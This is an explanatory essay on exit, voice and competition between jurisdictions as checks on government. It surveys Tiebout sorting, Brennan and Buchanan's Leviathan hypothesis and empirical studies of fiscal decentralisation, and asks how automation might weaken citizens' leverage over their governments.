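# Exit, voice and competition between jurisdictions as a check on governments in an automated economy

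## What exit and voice mean, and why automation puts them in question

People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and social scientists have since applied the terms to firms, schools, parties and states. People exit a government by leaving its jurisdiction, or moving their wealth out of it, because of how it governs. They use voice when they try to change it from within, by voting, protesting, petitioning, lobbying or funding campaigns. A jurisdiction is any unit that makes and enforces its own rules and taxes, so municipalities count as well as states. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that makes a dissatisfied member stay, at least for a time.

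Suppose a gym stops repairing its showers. One member cancels and joins the gym across the road, which is exit. Another complains to the manager and starts a petition, which is voice. Someone who has trained there for ten years with the same friends may put up with cold water for a few months, hoping the petition succeeds. This is loyalty, and it gives voice time to work.

A shopkeeper in a city whose licensing officials have begun to ask for bribes can vote against the mayor, give money to a challenger or take the story to a newspaper. She can also move her shop to the next town, or keep it where it is and move her savings abroad, which counts as exit too. If her parents live nearby, she may stay for years after a newcomer would have left. Leaving is much harder for her than for the gym member, and she can do it only if there is another town where she is allowed to settle.

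### Pressure and escape

If she leaves, perhaps along with others, the city may respond by cleaning up the licensing office. This is the pressure effect of exit, the improvement in a government's conduct that comes from departures or the threat of them. Separately, she may be better off in the next town whether or not her old city changes, which is the escape effect.

Escape and pressure can each occur without the other. If the mayor never notices the empty shop, the shopkeeper has escaped without putting pressure on anyone. Similarly, a refugee may gain enormously by leaving a dictatorship while the dictator is glad to be rid of him. But if the mayor hears that forty shopkeepers are looking at premises elsewhere and sacks the corrupt officials, the pressure has worked before anyone has moved, and it benefits people who could never have afforded to leave.

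The pressure a departure puts on a government depends on what the government loses by it. A resident's net contribution is what the government gains from having her, in taxes and other value, minus what she costs it. Suppose a bad policy is worth 10 million a year to the people in power and drives out 1,000 residents whose net contribution averages 15,000 a year. The departures cost them 15 million, so they have a reason to drop the policy. If the average is only 1,000, the departures cost 1 million and the policy is still profitable. If the average is below zero, the departures save money overall. The escape effect does not depend on these amounts, since the shopkeeper's life in the next town is the same whatever her old city loses when she leaves.

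### Why governments have needed their people

The worry about automation concerns that average, and it starts from a claim about why governments treat people tolerably.

Governments have depended on their residents as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and people in each of these roles can refuse to cooperate. Workers strike or emigrate, taxpayers hide income, conscripts desert and clerks work slowly. When many people refuse, rulers lose money and sometimes office, so rulers who expect this have a reason to make concessions in advance, such as schools, courts or the vote. If machines come to do the work, generate the tax revenue, fight and administer, the same refusals would hurt rulers much less, and rulers would have less reason to make concessions. A strike is voice and emigration is exit, but both put pressure on rulers because rulers depend on residents, so automation would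 weaken both.

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, frames the argument in terms of what elites stand to lose. Dictatorship was the normal form of the state for about five thousand years, and democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so it might end, as it did in ancient Greece. To explain democracy's spread, he borrows a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they fear the voters' policies less or fear a revolt more. Industrialization brought about both changes. A factory is harder to divide than an estate, and its owner can threaten to build elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from public schooling because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, crowded cities and mass armies made commoners dangerous. Full automation would undo most of this. Machines could suppress protests, strikes would be pointless,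 and a large class living on welfare payments would have every reason to demand radical redistribution.

Garfinkel thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not, though he warns against putting much trust in any of these theories. The historical half of his case seems weaker. He lists trends that have not reversed, including the rise of the state and the spread of Christianity and Islam, and two centuries of data cannot show whether the rise of democracy will reverse.

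*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how voters could lose influence over the state without any elite plotting against them. It distinguishes the explicit influence people have, mainly through elections, from the implicit influence they have because the state needs them to function. Even totalitarian governments have needed guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup, and a government cannot treat the part of the population that supplies them too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. Competition between states pushes each government to automate, because one that insists on human soldiers and administrators risks falling behind. In the milder version of this future, elections continue and public services may even improve, but votes have less and less effect on what the state does.

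Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. Once AI systems earn the money, educating a workforce brings no return, so Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect education, as rentier states (those that live on income such as oil revenue) often do. They also think democracy is probably a precondition for avoiding this outcome, which would mean relying heavily on voice just as people lose the economic importance that supports it.

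All three accounts rest on the inference that because leverage won people their rights, they would lose those rights without it. This does not necessarily follow. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter pays tax, and politicians court pensioners who cost the treasury more than they bring in. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, but it suggests that voice has some legal basis independent of economic contribution. Exit has much less. A mayor who fears a shopkeeper's vote loses nothing electorally when she moves away, and he gains if she supported his opponent. Her departure hurts him mostly through the loss of her net contribution to the treasury. Where elections are real, automation therefore looks more dangerous to the pressure that exit puts on governments than to voice.

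### Wages that survive and still stop mattering

All of this could be true even if people can still earn a living. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and the stock of compute grows without limit. The stock is still finite at any given moment, so compute that replaces a nurse cannot run a power station at the same time. A nurse who works therefore frees compute for other uses, and an employer will pay her up to the price of that compute, because beyond it the machine is cheaper.

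In symbols, let *c* be the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work she can do, and *A* the output that one more unit of compute yields. Her wage settles at *A* × *c* if machines do that work alongside her. It settles somewhat lower if people alone still do it, since the reason nobody has automated such work is that plenty of people are available to do it cheaply. Either way the wage has a ceiling, and the ceiling stays where it is while the economy grows. Labour's share of total income can be no larger than

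*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *H* is the compute it would take to replicate all human work and *Q* is the compute the economy has. When *Q* is nine times *H*, the share is at most 10%. When *Q* is 999 times *H*, it is at most 0.1%, and wages need not have dropped by a cent in between. The rest goes to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers today and perhaps 10^54 in the very long run, so the share has a long way to fall.

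Workers fare better in Restrepo's model than the paper's title suggests. Their total wages never fall below the level before automation, although particular groups can lose badly along the way. This result depends on markets being competitive and on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. Kulveit and colleagues worry about other scarce inputs, because machines might outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable. Drago and Laine think that many people may not earn a subsistence wage at all. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, but he expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

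Labour's share of income matters more for exit than the wage does. A government in Restrepo's economy could lose all its wage-earners and keep nearly all of its tax base, provided the compute and its owners stayed. Still, a resident who earns a wage may pay slightly more in tax than the government spends on her, which would give it some reason to keep her. The model does not imply that her net contribution is exactly zero.

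### Where labour stands in late 2026

Full automation has not happened, and the labour market of the United States, which leads in AI, does not look close to it. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October and 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The market is somewhat weaker than that rate suggests. Employers shed a net 6,000 jobs in November, and the rate has fallen over the year because retirements and a crackdown on immigration have shrunk the workforce. Still, there were 1.09 vacancies for every unemployed person in October. AI is also creating manual work at present. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) puts the year's gains at 95,000 jobs in construction and 101,000 in factories, and attributes part of them to the building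 of data centres.

The best-known sign of trouble concerns young workers. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records from the American company ADP to track employment in occupations ranked by their exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). The study estimates the gap at 19%, up from 13% a year before. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer beginners, and wages have hardly moved. Across all ages, there is little or no difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

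Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the pattern descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect, according to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek report on the revision. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and account for interest rates and remote work. But it narrows when they account for education, and some of the diverging trends began before generative AI was widespread. The ADP sample also shows larger gaps than national surveys do.

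Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found less cause for concern in one such survey, the US government's household data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among them did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but have stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly. Both studies may be right, since a graduate who cannot get a job exposed to AI can take another kind, and those kinds have been growing.

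Employment is an indirect measure of leverage, which depends on the revenue a government would lose. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average OECD country (a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2022. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. Judging by these figures, governments still get their revenue largely from people who work.

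### What an effective exit requires

If the premise did come true, whether the shopkeeper could still protect herself by leaving would depend on a chain of conditions.

1. Her government has to mind losing her.
2. Some other jurisdiction has to admit her, and its government will be asking what she is worth to it.
3. Her own government has to let her go.
4. Her wealth has to come with her. Today a migrant with empty pockets still carries her ability to work across the border; the smaller the part of her income that comes from work, the more she depends on assets or on payments that may stop when she leaves.
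5. Her old government must not pursue her, for example by taxing what she has taken out or by persuading her new government to hand over her or her money.

Someone who moves only her savings does not have to meet the second condition, because she needs a foreign bank but not a visa. Escape requires the last four conditions for anyone who moves in person. Pressure requires all five, because a government has little reason to fear a threat to leave that the resident cannot carry out.

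## How moving between jurisdictions is supposed to discipline government

Economists' standard account of why a government might mind losing residents began as an answer to a different question. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a town can learn what its residents would pay for police, parks and schools. He proposed that people reveal this by choosing where to live based on the mix of taxes and public services each jurisdiction offers, which economists call Tiebout sorting. Many economists also believe that sorting keeps governments efficient and honest, but that is a further claim that needs more support.

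### The problem Tiebout answered

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for anybody else. A flood wall is a public good because it protects everyone behind it at once, unlike a loaf of bread, which is gone once someone eats it.

Suppose a wall would cost 300,000 and protect 100 households, each of which would pay up to 5,000 for it. The wall is worth building, since it is worth 500,000 to the households in total. But if the town bills each household according to what it says the wall is worth to it, each does better by naming a very low figure and letting the neighbours cover the cost. When every household does this, the claims total less than 300,000 and the town builds nothing. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's general statement of the problem from 1954: "it is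 in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". A baker does not have this problem, because a customer who refuses to pay gets no bread. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised system of prices could find the right amount of a public good such as the wall.

Tiebout accepted that people can pretend not to care about goods that a national government provides, such as defence, and still benefit from them. He thought local services were different because people can choose among them by moving. Someone leaving the city for the suburbs compares schools, beaches, roads and tax bills. To use the good schools, he has to live where residents pay for them, so he can't avoid paying by pretending not to care about schools.

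### The seven assumptions

The argument depends on strong assumptions, which Tiebout listed. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba 2007) describes them as the conditions under which small local governments resemble small firms in a competitive market.

1. People can move freely, and they settle in the town whose taxes and services suit them best.
2. They know what every town offers and respond to the differences.
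3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not restrict where they live. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividend income.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm people in another. (In reality, as he says, a town benefits when its neighbour sprays the elms against disease.)
6. Every town has a best size, the number of residents at which its services cost least per head.
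7. Towns below their best size try to attract residents, towns above it try to shed them, and towns that have reached it try to keep their numbers steady.

A town has a best size because something in it is in fixed supply. Tiebout imagines a seaside town of 13,000 people who want 500 yards of beach between them. The beach is 600 yards long, so a town of 26,000 would be 400 yards short. Anyone else who wants to live there has to accept the closest substitute, and how much they lose depends on how many similar towns there are.

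The campaign group Tax Justice Network has ridiculed the assumption that people live on dividends because it means "nobody does any real work". That might be a fair description of a fully automated economy. A person whose income does not come from a job can live anywhere she can receive it, so she has one less major reason to stay in a badly run town.

Automation could free people from having to live near a job, as Tiebout's model assumes, but it could also undermine the model's assumption that towns want residents. In the model, a town below its best size wants newcomers because they spread its fixed expenses over more people. This works only if newcomers pay their share. People who live on dividends can do so, but if a small group owned the machines, everyone else would have neither jobs nor dividends, and the town would gain nothing by attracting them. Automation would therefore satisfy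 both assumptions only if ownership were widespread.

### Three towns

Suppose 2,000 households, half of them with children, are spread over three towns. Each town has 1,000 houses, and 1,000 households is also its best size. Basic services such as roads and police cost 2,000 a year per household and are worth 3,000 to each. Good schools cost another 6,000 per household. They are worth 10,000 a year to a household with children and 1,000 to one without, perhaps because it likes having educated neighbours. In one of the towns, Carr, the officials keep any money they do not spend.

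| Town | Yearly tax | Services | Gain to a family | Gain to a childless household | Families at the start | Childless households at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 8,000 | Basic services, good schools | 5,000 | −4,000 | 400 | 250 |
| Birch | 2,000 | Basic services | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 400 |
| Carr | 5,000 | Basic services | −2,000 | −2,000 | 350 | 350 |

The 600 families outside Ashby move there, and the 600 childless households outside Birch move to Birch. Both towns are now full and stop approving new houses. Carr is empty, and its officials have lost the 2.1 million a year they were taking from 700 households.

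If Carr's officials expect this, they can cut the tax to 2,000. Carr's 350 childless households then have no reason to leave, though the families still move to Ashby for the schools. Birch ends up with 650 households instead of 1,000, so Birch and Carr are both short of residents and have to watch each other's tax rates. The families who left benefit from the escape effect, while the pressure effect saves each childless household in Carr 3,000 a year.

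If Carr's residents had no income to tax, their net contribution would be negative, and if they all left, the officials would save the 1.4 million a year they spend on roads and police.

Tiebout says little about officials. Taxes and services are fixed in his model, so people move to the towns that suit them, and towns don't adapt to attract people. He mentions pressure on officials in a footnote, where he writes that a city manager whose costs exceed those of similar towns "will find himself out of a job". Someone, presumably a council or the voters, still has to dismiss the manager. That dismissal is an exercise of voice, and neighbouring towns help mainly by letting residents compare their taxes with those elsewhere.

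Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, rejects this way of rescuing the model. In *Hatfield for Tiebout*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he argues that the whole point of the theory is that mobility restrains officials without help from elections. Mayors are supposed to fear governing an empty town, but Caplan doubts that they do. In another post, he imagines a mayor who tries to replace overpaid school gym coaches. In Tiebout's model, people and investment would pour in, but Caplan expects that real voters would call the mayor a monster and vote him out. In *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, he adds that if the model were true, everything local governments do, from public schools to zoning, would have to be the best available, because competition would have eliminated anything worse. This is a good argument against the claim that towns compete perfectly, but it doesn't settle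 whether a town that has lost a tenth of its taxpayers will be governed better than one that has lost none.

### When the result fails

Even if officials want residents, people may not sort themselves well. *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley, 1981) gives a rigorous version of the theory in which people settle down and no rearrangement could help one person without hurting another. This version needs such special assumptions that its public goods are essentially private. Bewley's examples show that under weaker assumptions, people may never settle, or may settle in a way that leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

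In one variant of his model, Tiebout supposes that doubling a town's population doubles the services it needs. Nothing then stops people from splitting into ever smaller towns, and he remarks that each person could end up as her own municipal government. The assumption holds for bread but not for a flood wall, which costs less per head in a large town than in a small one. If towns must be large to provide such services cheaply, a region may have room for only a few of them, and a few towns compete less than many.

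Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, likewise found that competition among communities is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions. But competition can improve a government a good deal without making it ideal, so these results matter more to an economist looking for the ideal amount of street lighting than to a resident who wants less corruption.

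### Land stays behind

The objection from land is more damaging because it applies even when moving is free. Carr emptied in the example because the region had 3,000 houses for 2,000 households. If 1,000 more childless households arrive, people need every house. If Carr's tax then returns to 5,000, a childless household there pays 3,000 a year more than one in Birch for the same services, so buyers will pay less for a house in Carr. At an interest rate of 5%, 3,000 a year forever is worth 60,000, so houses in Carr sell for 60,000 less than identical houses in Birch. At that price buyers are content to live in Carr, so it stays full and its officials take 3 million a year.

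Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz showed in 1981 that governments can extract income from land even when many jurisdictions compete for residents who can move freely, because landowners cannot take their land with them.

House prices in Carr fall because buyers take future taxes and services into account, which economists call capitalisation. Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, argues that owners therefore cannot escape the excess tax by leaving. An owner who stays pays it every year, and one who sells pays it all at once, because the buyer deducts the future tax from the price. Leaving protects owners only from bad policies that buyers do not yet expect. Caplan concludes that elections, which work imperfectly, are the only real check on local governments. His argument concerned the property tax, and Powell (2004), in *Competition and Monopoly Power in Local Government*, extended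 it to most taxes on people who own property. Tenants have no house to sell at a loss, but they also gain less by leaving, because rents in Carr will be lower too.

Officials who live off land have a reason to make it valuable, which softens this conclusion. In an exchange that Caplan (2012) posted, a correspondent argues that clever rulers would provide an efficient set of services and then tax away the land value for themselves, and Caplan agrees. Competition would then discourage waste but leave the officials rich.

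Falling prices also make homeowners angry. *Land Supply, House Price Capitalization* (2017) describes earlier theoretical work in which homeowners vote for whatever level of services maximises the value of their houses, even if they would prefer a different level, because they can sell at the high price and move. Carr's owners are each 60,000 poorer, so they have a strong reason to vote the officials out.

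Both considerations assume that land is valuable because people want to live on it. If machines outbid people for land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a town's land prices could stay high however badly it treated its residents.

### Evidence that people sort

Oates (1969), in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, looked for capitalisation in 53 New Jersey suburbs of New York with between 10,000 and 50,000 residents. He related the median value of owner-occupied houses to the property tax rate and school spending per pupil, allowing for distance to Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes. House values also affect how much a town taxes and spends, so he used two-stage least squares, a statistical method that tries to isolate the effect of taxes and spending on house values.

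Raising the tax rate from 2% to 3% without improving services lowered the value of a $20,000 house by about $1,500, roughly two-thirds of the $2,260 that buyers would have deducted if they had counted all of the future tax. Raising school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil increased the value by about $1,200. Oates warned that these estimates indicated only orders of magnitude.

Buyers evidently knew and cared about taxes and schools, as Tiebout's theory requires. But the $1,500 is equally consistent with Caplan's argument, because an owner who sold up after a pointless tax rise had already lost, through a lower sale price, much of what she hoped to save by leaving. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar raised a different doubt in 1974, that if builders could put up new towns wherever people wanted them, houses near good schools would not sell at a premium for long. The price differences in New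 Jersey may therefore show that sorting was incomplete. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* reports a pattern more like Carr, with property worth less in cities that pay their public workers significantly more than similar workers earn in other cities.

House prices are only indirect evidence that anyone moves. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, counted residents. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles half a mile across and compared population changes between 1990 and 2000 with changes in nearby toxic emissions, which large polluters must report to the federal government. About 10% of the circles had such a polluter nearby at the start. Over the decade, 4% of circles lost all their exposure to these emissions and 1% gained some. To avoid mistaking a local slump for an effect of pollution, they also compared circles within the same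 school district or postcode.

Circles that were polluted at the start lost 10 to 16% of their population relative to clean ones. New pollution was associated with a relative loss of 5 to 9%, although several of these estimates were not statistically significant, and the end of pollution was associated with a gain of 5 to 7%. These estimates weight all circles equally, regardless of population. When Banzhaf and Walsh gave more crowded circles more weight, the loss from existing pollution was about 3 to 5% and the gain from its ending about 3%, while most estimates for new pollution were indistinguishable from zero. Earlier researchers had found little change in who lived around hazardous waste sites. Banzhaf and Walsh suspect that those researchers missed local moves because they used census tracts, some of which cover more than a thousand square miles in California.

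Some people do move when local conditions change, though not very many in ten years. Banzhaf and Walsh's study cannot show whether governments respond, because it tracks emissions from industrial sites and not the taxes or conduct of any town. It is also poor evidence about moves between countries. Banzhaf and Walsh expect people to move mostly within a metropolitan area, because family, career and other networks keep them there. Automation would remove only the career tie.

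### Sorting by income, and zoning

People who can pay more for clean air or good schools outbid the rest. In the model that Banzhaf and Walsh use, households differ only in income and sort perfectly by it, with the richest in the best and most expensive places. The Californian data are consistent with this. Average household income rose by about $23,000 over the decade, but by $2,000 to $3,000 less in circular study areas that had pollution at the start. The pattern is less robust when crowded areas get more weight.

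Towns also have a financial reason to keep poorer people out. Tiebout in effect assumed that everyone in a town pays the same tax for the same services, but under a property tax, a household's bill depends on the value of its home. Suppose Ashby raises its 8,000 per household through a 2% tax on houses worth 400,000. A family that moves into a flat worth 100,000 pays 2,000 for services that cost 8,000, and its neighbours have to cover the other 6,000. Calabrese, Epple and Romano conclude that a single central government is often more efficient than many local ones that rely on property taxes, because poorer households move into richer towns and pay less than their services cost.

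In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Hamilton proposed fixing this problem by having each town use zoning to set a minimum house value, an idea discussed in *The Property Tax as a Capital Tax*. Nobody can then live in Ashby without paying the full 8,000, and the market for towns works again. *The Market for Local Public Goods* (Banzhaf 2014) defends the comparison with markets on similar grounds and treats zoning as helping them function. Tiebout had already mentioned zoning laws, along with "implicit agreements among realtors", as ways for a town to keep its population steady. Under Hamilton's proposal, however, a family that could afford only the flat can't live in Ashby. The family can still choose among the towns that allow cheap houses, but those towns raise less money from the same tax rate, and their schools are likely to be worse.

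## Whether decentralisation has restrained government

The studies of New Jersey and California suggest that people notice what towns offer and that some move. This does not show that officials behave better because residents can leave. Economists have mostly tested that claim indirectly, by asking whether governments tax and spend less when they compete with many others.

### The Leviathan hypothesis

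Whereas Tiebout had started from what residents want, Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, started from the worst case for officials' behaviour. They assumed that a government wants as much revenue as possible for its own purposes, as Carr's officials did, and that elections do not stop it. They called such a government a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state.

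The officials' surplus is *S* = *R* − *G*, where *R* is revenue and *G* is what they spend on public services. If they have to spend a fixed share *α* of revenue on services, this becomes

*S* = (1 − *α*) × *R*

Carr's 700 households paid 3.5 million a year and got services costing 1.4 million, so *α*, the share of revenue spent on services, was 0.4, and the officials kept 2.1 million. With *α* fixed, officials can keep more only by raising more revenue, which is why Brennan and Buchanan treat maximising the surplus and maximising revenue as the same thing.

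Brennan and Buchanan argue that the freedom to leave can partly replace constitutional limits on what such a government may tax. Suppose moving costs nothing, nobody prefers one place to another, and no place offers better earnings than the rest. A government that charges more than its services are worth then loses everyone, so its surplus falls to zero without any written rule. In reality, people prefer some places, and some places are more productive. Brennan and Buchanan say that only jurisdictions with "neither sunny beaches nor oil beneath the rocks" may escape exploitation altogether. They would therefore keep written limits as well, especially on central governments, which people find harder to leave.

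Their prediction is that "total government intrusion into the economy should be smaller" where localities raise and spend more of the money themselves. It should also be smaller where jurisdictions are small and similar, and where they have fewer special advantages to exploit. Researchers usually test this with an equation of the form

size of government = *a* + *b* × decentralisation + other influences

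and the hypothesis predicts that *b* is negative.

As an informal test, Brennan and Buchanan noted that local governments do not raise property taxes to the level that would bring in the most revenue, perhaps because people would leave. But homeowners also vote, so this does not show how much of the restraint comes from exit and how much from voice.

### The early tests

Wallace Oates ran the pioneering test in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), which compared 43 countries and, separately, the 48 contiguous US states to see whether more centralised government was larger. For countries, he related total government revenue as a share of GDP to the central government's share of revenue or spending. For states, he related state and local taxes as a share of personal income to the state government's share of the total and to the number of local governments. No measure of centralisation had a statistically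 significant effect in the predicted direction, according to Golem's review of this literature, *Fiscal decentralisation and the size of government* (2010).

States may be too large for such a test, since few people will move to another state because of a tax. In 1986, Michael Nelson looked below the state level, using US data for the 1976–77 fiscal year. The state government's share of taxes made no difference, but he found some evidence that states divided into a larger number of relatively homogeneous local units raised less revenue. In 1989, Kevin Forbes and Ernest Zampelli studied 345 counties in 157 metropolitan areas, where people can change county without changing job. Contrary to the hypothesis, counties with more competitors nearby did not collect less revenue.

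Michael Marlow got the opposite result in 1988, using data for the United States as a whole from 1946 to 1985. Total government spending was lower relative to national income when state and local governments did a larger share of the spending. Much of this relationship could be arithmetic, which weakens it as evidence that decentralisation restrains government. Suppose state and local governments spend 10% of national income and the federal government spends 15%, so the state and local share of spending is 40%. If a war raises federal spending to 20% of income, that share falls to 33% while total spending rises from 25% to 30%. Marlow's method would count this as centralisation making government bigger, even though nobody has moved and no states have competed with each other.

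### Local taxes and central grants

These tests also left out revenue sharing, which Brennan and Buchanan had warned about and compared to a cartel. Local governments would prefer not to compete, and a central government can help them avoid it by collecting a uniform tax and sharing out the proceeds. A town that tries to attract residents with lower taxes can lose part of its grant, and someone who moves from Carr to Birch pays the same tax in both places.

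Two towns might each spend 10 million a year, one funded by its own income tax and the other by a grant from the capital. A measure based on spending treats them as equally decentralised. But if a tenth of the taxpayers leave, the self-financing town loses about 1 million, while the other may lose nothing. The International Monetary Fund's statistics, which most cross-country researchers used, made this problem worse because, as Golem explains, they did not separate taxes that localities set themselves from their automatic shares of national taxes.

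In *Reviving Leviathan*, Rodden (2003) distinguished decentralisation funded by locally controlled taxes from decentralisation funded by other sources, such as grants. Using 1985–95 averages for 19 OECD countries, where he had better data on which taxes local governments controlled, he found that the public sector as a whole was smaller if decentralised governments relied mainly on such taxes. It was larger if they relied on grants, shared revenue or local taxes that the centre regulated. He also followed 44 countries from 1978 to 1997, using cruder IMF data, and found that government grew faster as grants paid for more of its spending. Central governments that gave more to localities apparently did not cut their own spending, and localities spent what they received.

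Jing Jin and Heng-fu Zou found a similar split in 32 countries between 1980 and 1994. Total government was larger where localities did more of the spending and smaller where they raised more of the revenue. Fiva's *New Evidence on Fiscal Decentralization and the Size of Government* (2005) used better data on local tax powers and found the same two results in 18 OECD countries. Within Switzerland, Lars Feld and colleagues found that cantons (the Swiss equivalent of US states) raised less revenue per person between 1980 and 1998 where their municipalities collected a larger share of it. They attributed this mainly to the cantons' wide powers to set their own taxes. Qiao, Ding and Liu's *Fiscal Decentralization and Government Size*, which covers 76 countries from 1972 to 2013, also associates decentralisation with smaller government and finds that a country's level of democracy affects the relationship.

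The distinction probably accounts for some of the disagreement among the early tests, but grants need not weaken restraint. The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market research institute, concludes that grants make US state and local governments less efficient, especially when they equalise revenue between places or share the cost of programmes. *Leviathans, Federal Transfers, and the Cartelization Hypothesis* argues instead, from theory alone, that equalisation can reinforce competition. If a jurisdiction's grant shrinks when its own revenue rises, greedy officials lose part of any extra revenue they extract, so equalisation acts as a tax on greed.

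### Whether smaller government is better government

Even a clear finding that competition shrinks government would not show whether residents benefit. One government might take 45% of national income and spend nearly all of it on hospitals and schools, while another takes 15% and its officials steal half of that. The larger government serves its residents better, but the smaller one would count as more restrained on every test described so far.

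Government size does not seem to be a good proxy for abuse in practice either. Kenworthy, in *The Good Society*, compared countries' public spending with the World Bank's index of government effectiveness for 2014 and found no association. In *The Impact of Government Size on Corruption*, Bonanno, Errico and colleagues (2024) pooled 450 estimates from 44 papers and found that whether bigger governments looked more or less corrupt depended partly on which indicator of corruption a paper used.

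Competition can also shrink a government that was doing nothing wrong. If a town's residents want a better school but its largest taxpayer would leave rather than help pay for it, an honest council may decide not to build it. Brennan and Buchanan describe an extreme case in which local governments have to provide services such as defence, which protect everyone in a country whether or not they pay. If moving were free, any town that taxed for these services would empty at once, so taxes and provision would both be zero. They accept that this is a loss, but argue that it could be smaller than the waste under a central Leviathan.

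Fiva found that local taxation was associated with a smaller public sector, which seems to have come from lower social security payments. Taxpayers might welcome this, but people who live on those payments are worse off, and they are not the residents governments fear losing.

A further difficulty is that countries choose how far to decentralise. Voters who distrust government may want both low taxes and local control, in which case the two would go together even if competition had no effect. Few researchers in Golem's review deal with this explicitly. Feld and colleagues tried to get round it by using earlier levels of decentralisation to predict later ones, but a canton's distrust of government may be old enough to explain both. Jorge Martinez-Vazquez and Ming-Hung Yao, who measured government by the number of its employees, instead used ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity to predict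 decentralisation. This does not fully solve the problem, because diversity might itself affect how many people a government employs.

### Swiss municipalities

Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, looked for a pattern that would distinguish useful competition from harmful competition. Swiss municipalities set their own income tax rates but differ in how much say residents have. In some, citizens vote on the rate by a show of hands at a town meeting. Others must hold a referendum on large fiscal decisions. In the rest, elected officials mostly decide, and Brülhart and Jametti treat these municipalities as the most likely to be Leviathans.

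The test depends on how a municipality's tax affects other governments. When a municipality raises its rate, some taxable income moves to its neighbours. It ignores their gain, so it tends to tax too little. A higher rate also shrinks the income that the canton taxes, and most of that loss falls on people elsewhere in the canton. The municipality ignores this too, so it tends to tax too much. Both tendencies are stronger in small municipalities, because a larger share of these effects falls outside their borders.

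Suppose that small municipalities under direct democracy tax more than large ones. Then the effect on the canton must be the stronger one, and taxes are already too high. If small municipalities run by officials still tax less than large ones, competition must be lowering an excessive tax, which is good for residents.

Brülhart and Jametti followed up to 365 Swiss municipalities from 1990 to 2009, covering about 48% of the country's population. They measured a municipality's smallness by the share of its canton's population living outside it, and controlled for differences such as population, area and the cantonal tax rate. Smaller municipalities taxed more under direct democracy, but this relationship disappeared where officials had more freedom.

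The estimates imply that officials set higher tax rates than citizens would, especially in municipalities with a large share of their canton's population. In the municipality with the largest share, about 37%, the rate would be 25% higher if officials set it, so a 4% tax would become 5%. In a typical municipality, with about 3% of the canton's population, the rate would be only 3% higher.

This is the best evidence so far that competition restrains officials in particular, but it is not strong. If competition benefited residents, small official-run municipalities would tax less than large ones. The estimated difference is slightly in that direction but not statistically significant. The data better support the weaker claim that fragmentation does less harm under officials than under direct democracy. Even this result lost significance when Brülhart and Jametti compared official-run municipalities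 only with those that hold town meetings and controlled for municipal characteristics. It held when they compared each municipality with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the 16 that changed how they set taxes.

Brülhart and Jametti expect competition to matter more in other federations, since Swiss officials have unusually little freedom. Voters can still force a referendum in half of the municipalities run by officials. Their guess is reasonable, but a study of Swiss towns cannot show how a government would behave if voters had no power over it. Voice also seems to have had a sizeable effect of its own in Switzerland. Patricia Funk and Christina Gathmann estimated in 2011 that compulsory budget referendums reduced cantonal spending by 12%.

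### When the tax base is machines

Rodden's distinction identifies when leaving costs a government money. Restraint appears where a government has to raise its own revenue from a tax base that can move. In the Swiss municipalities, this was mainly personal income, which supplied over 70% of their tax revenue. A municipality lost the tax on a resident's income when she moved away, so officials had a financial reason to keep residents.

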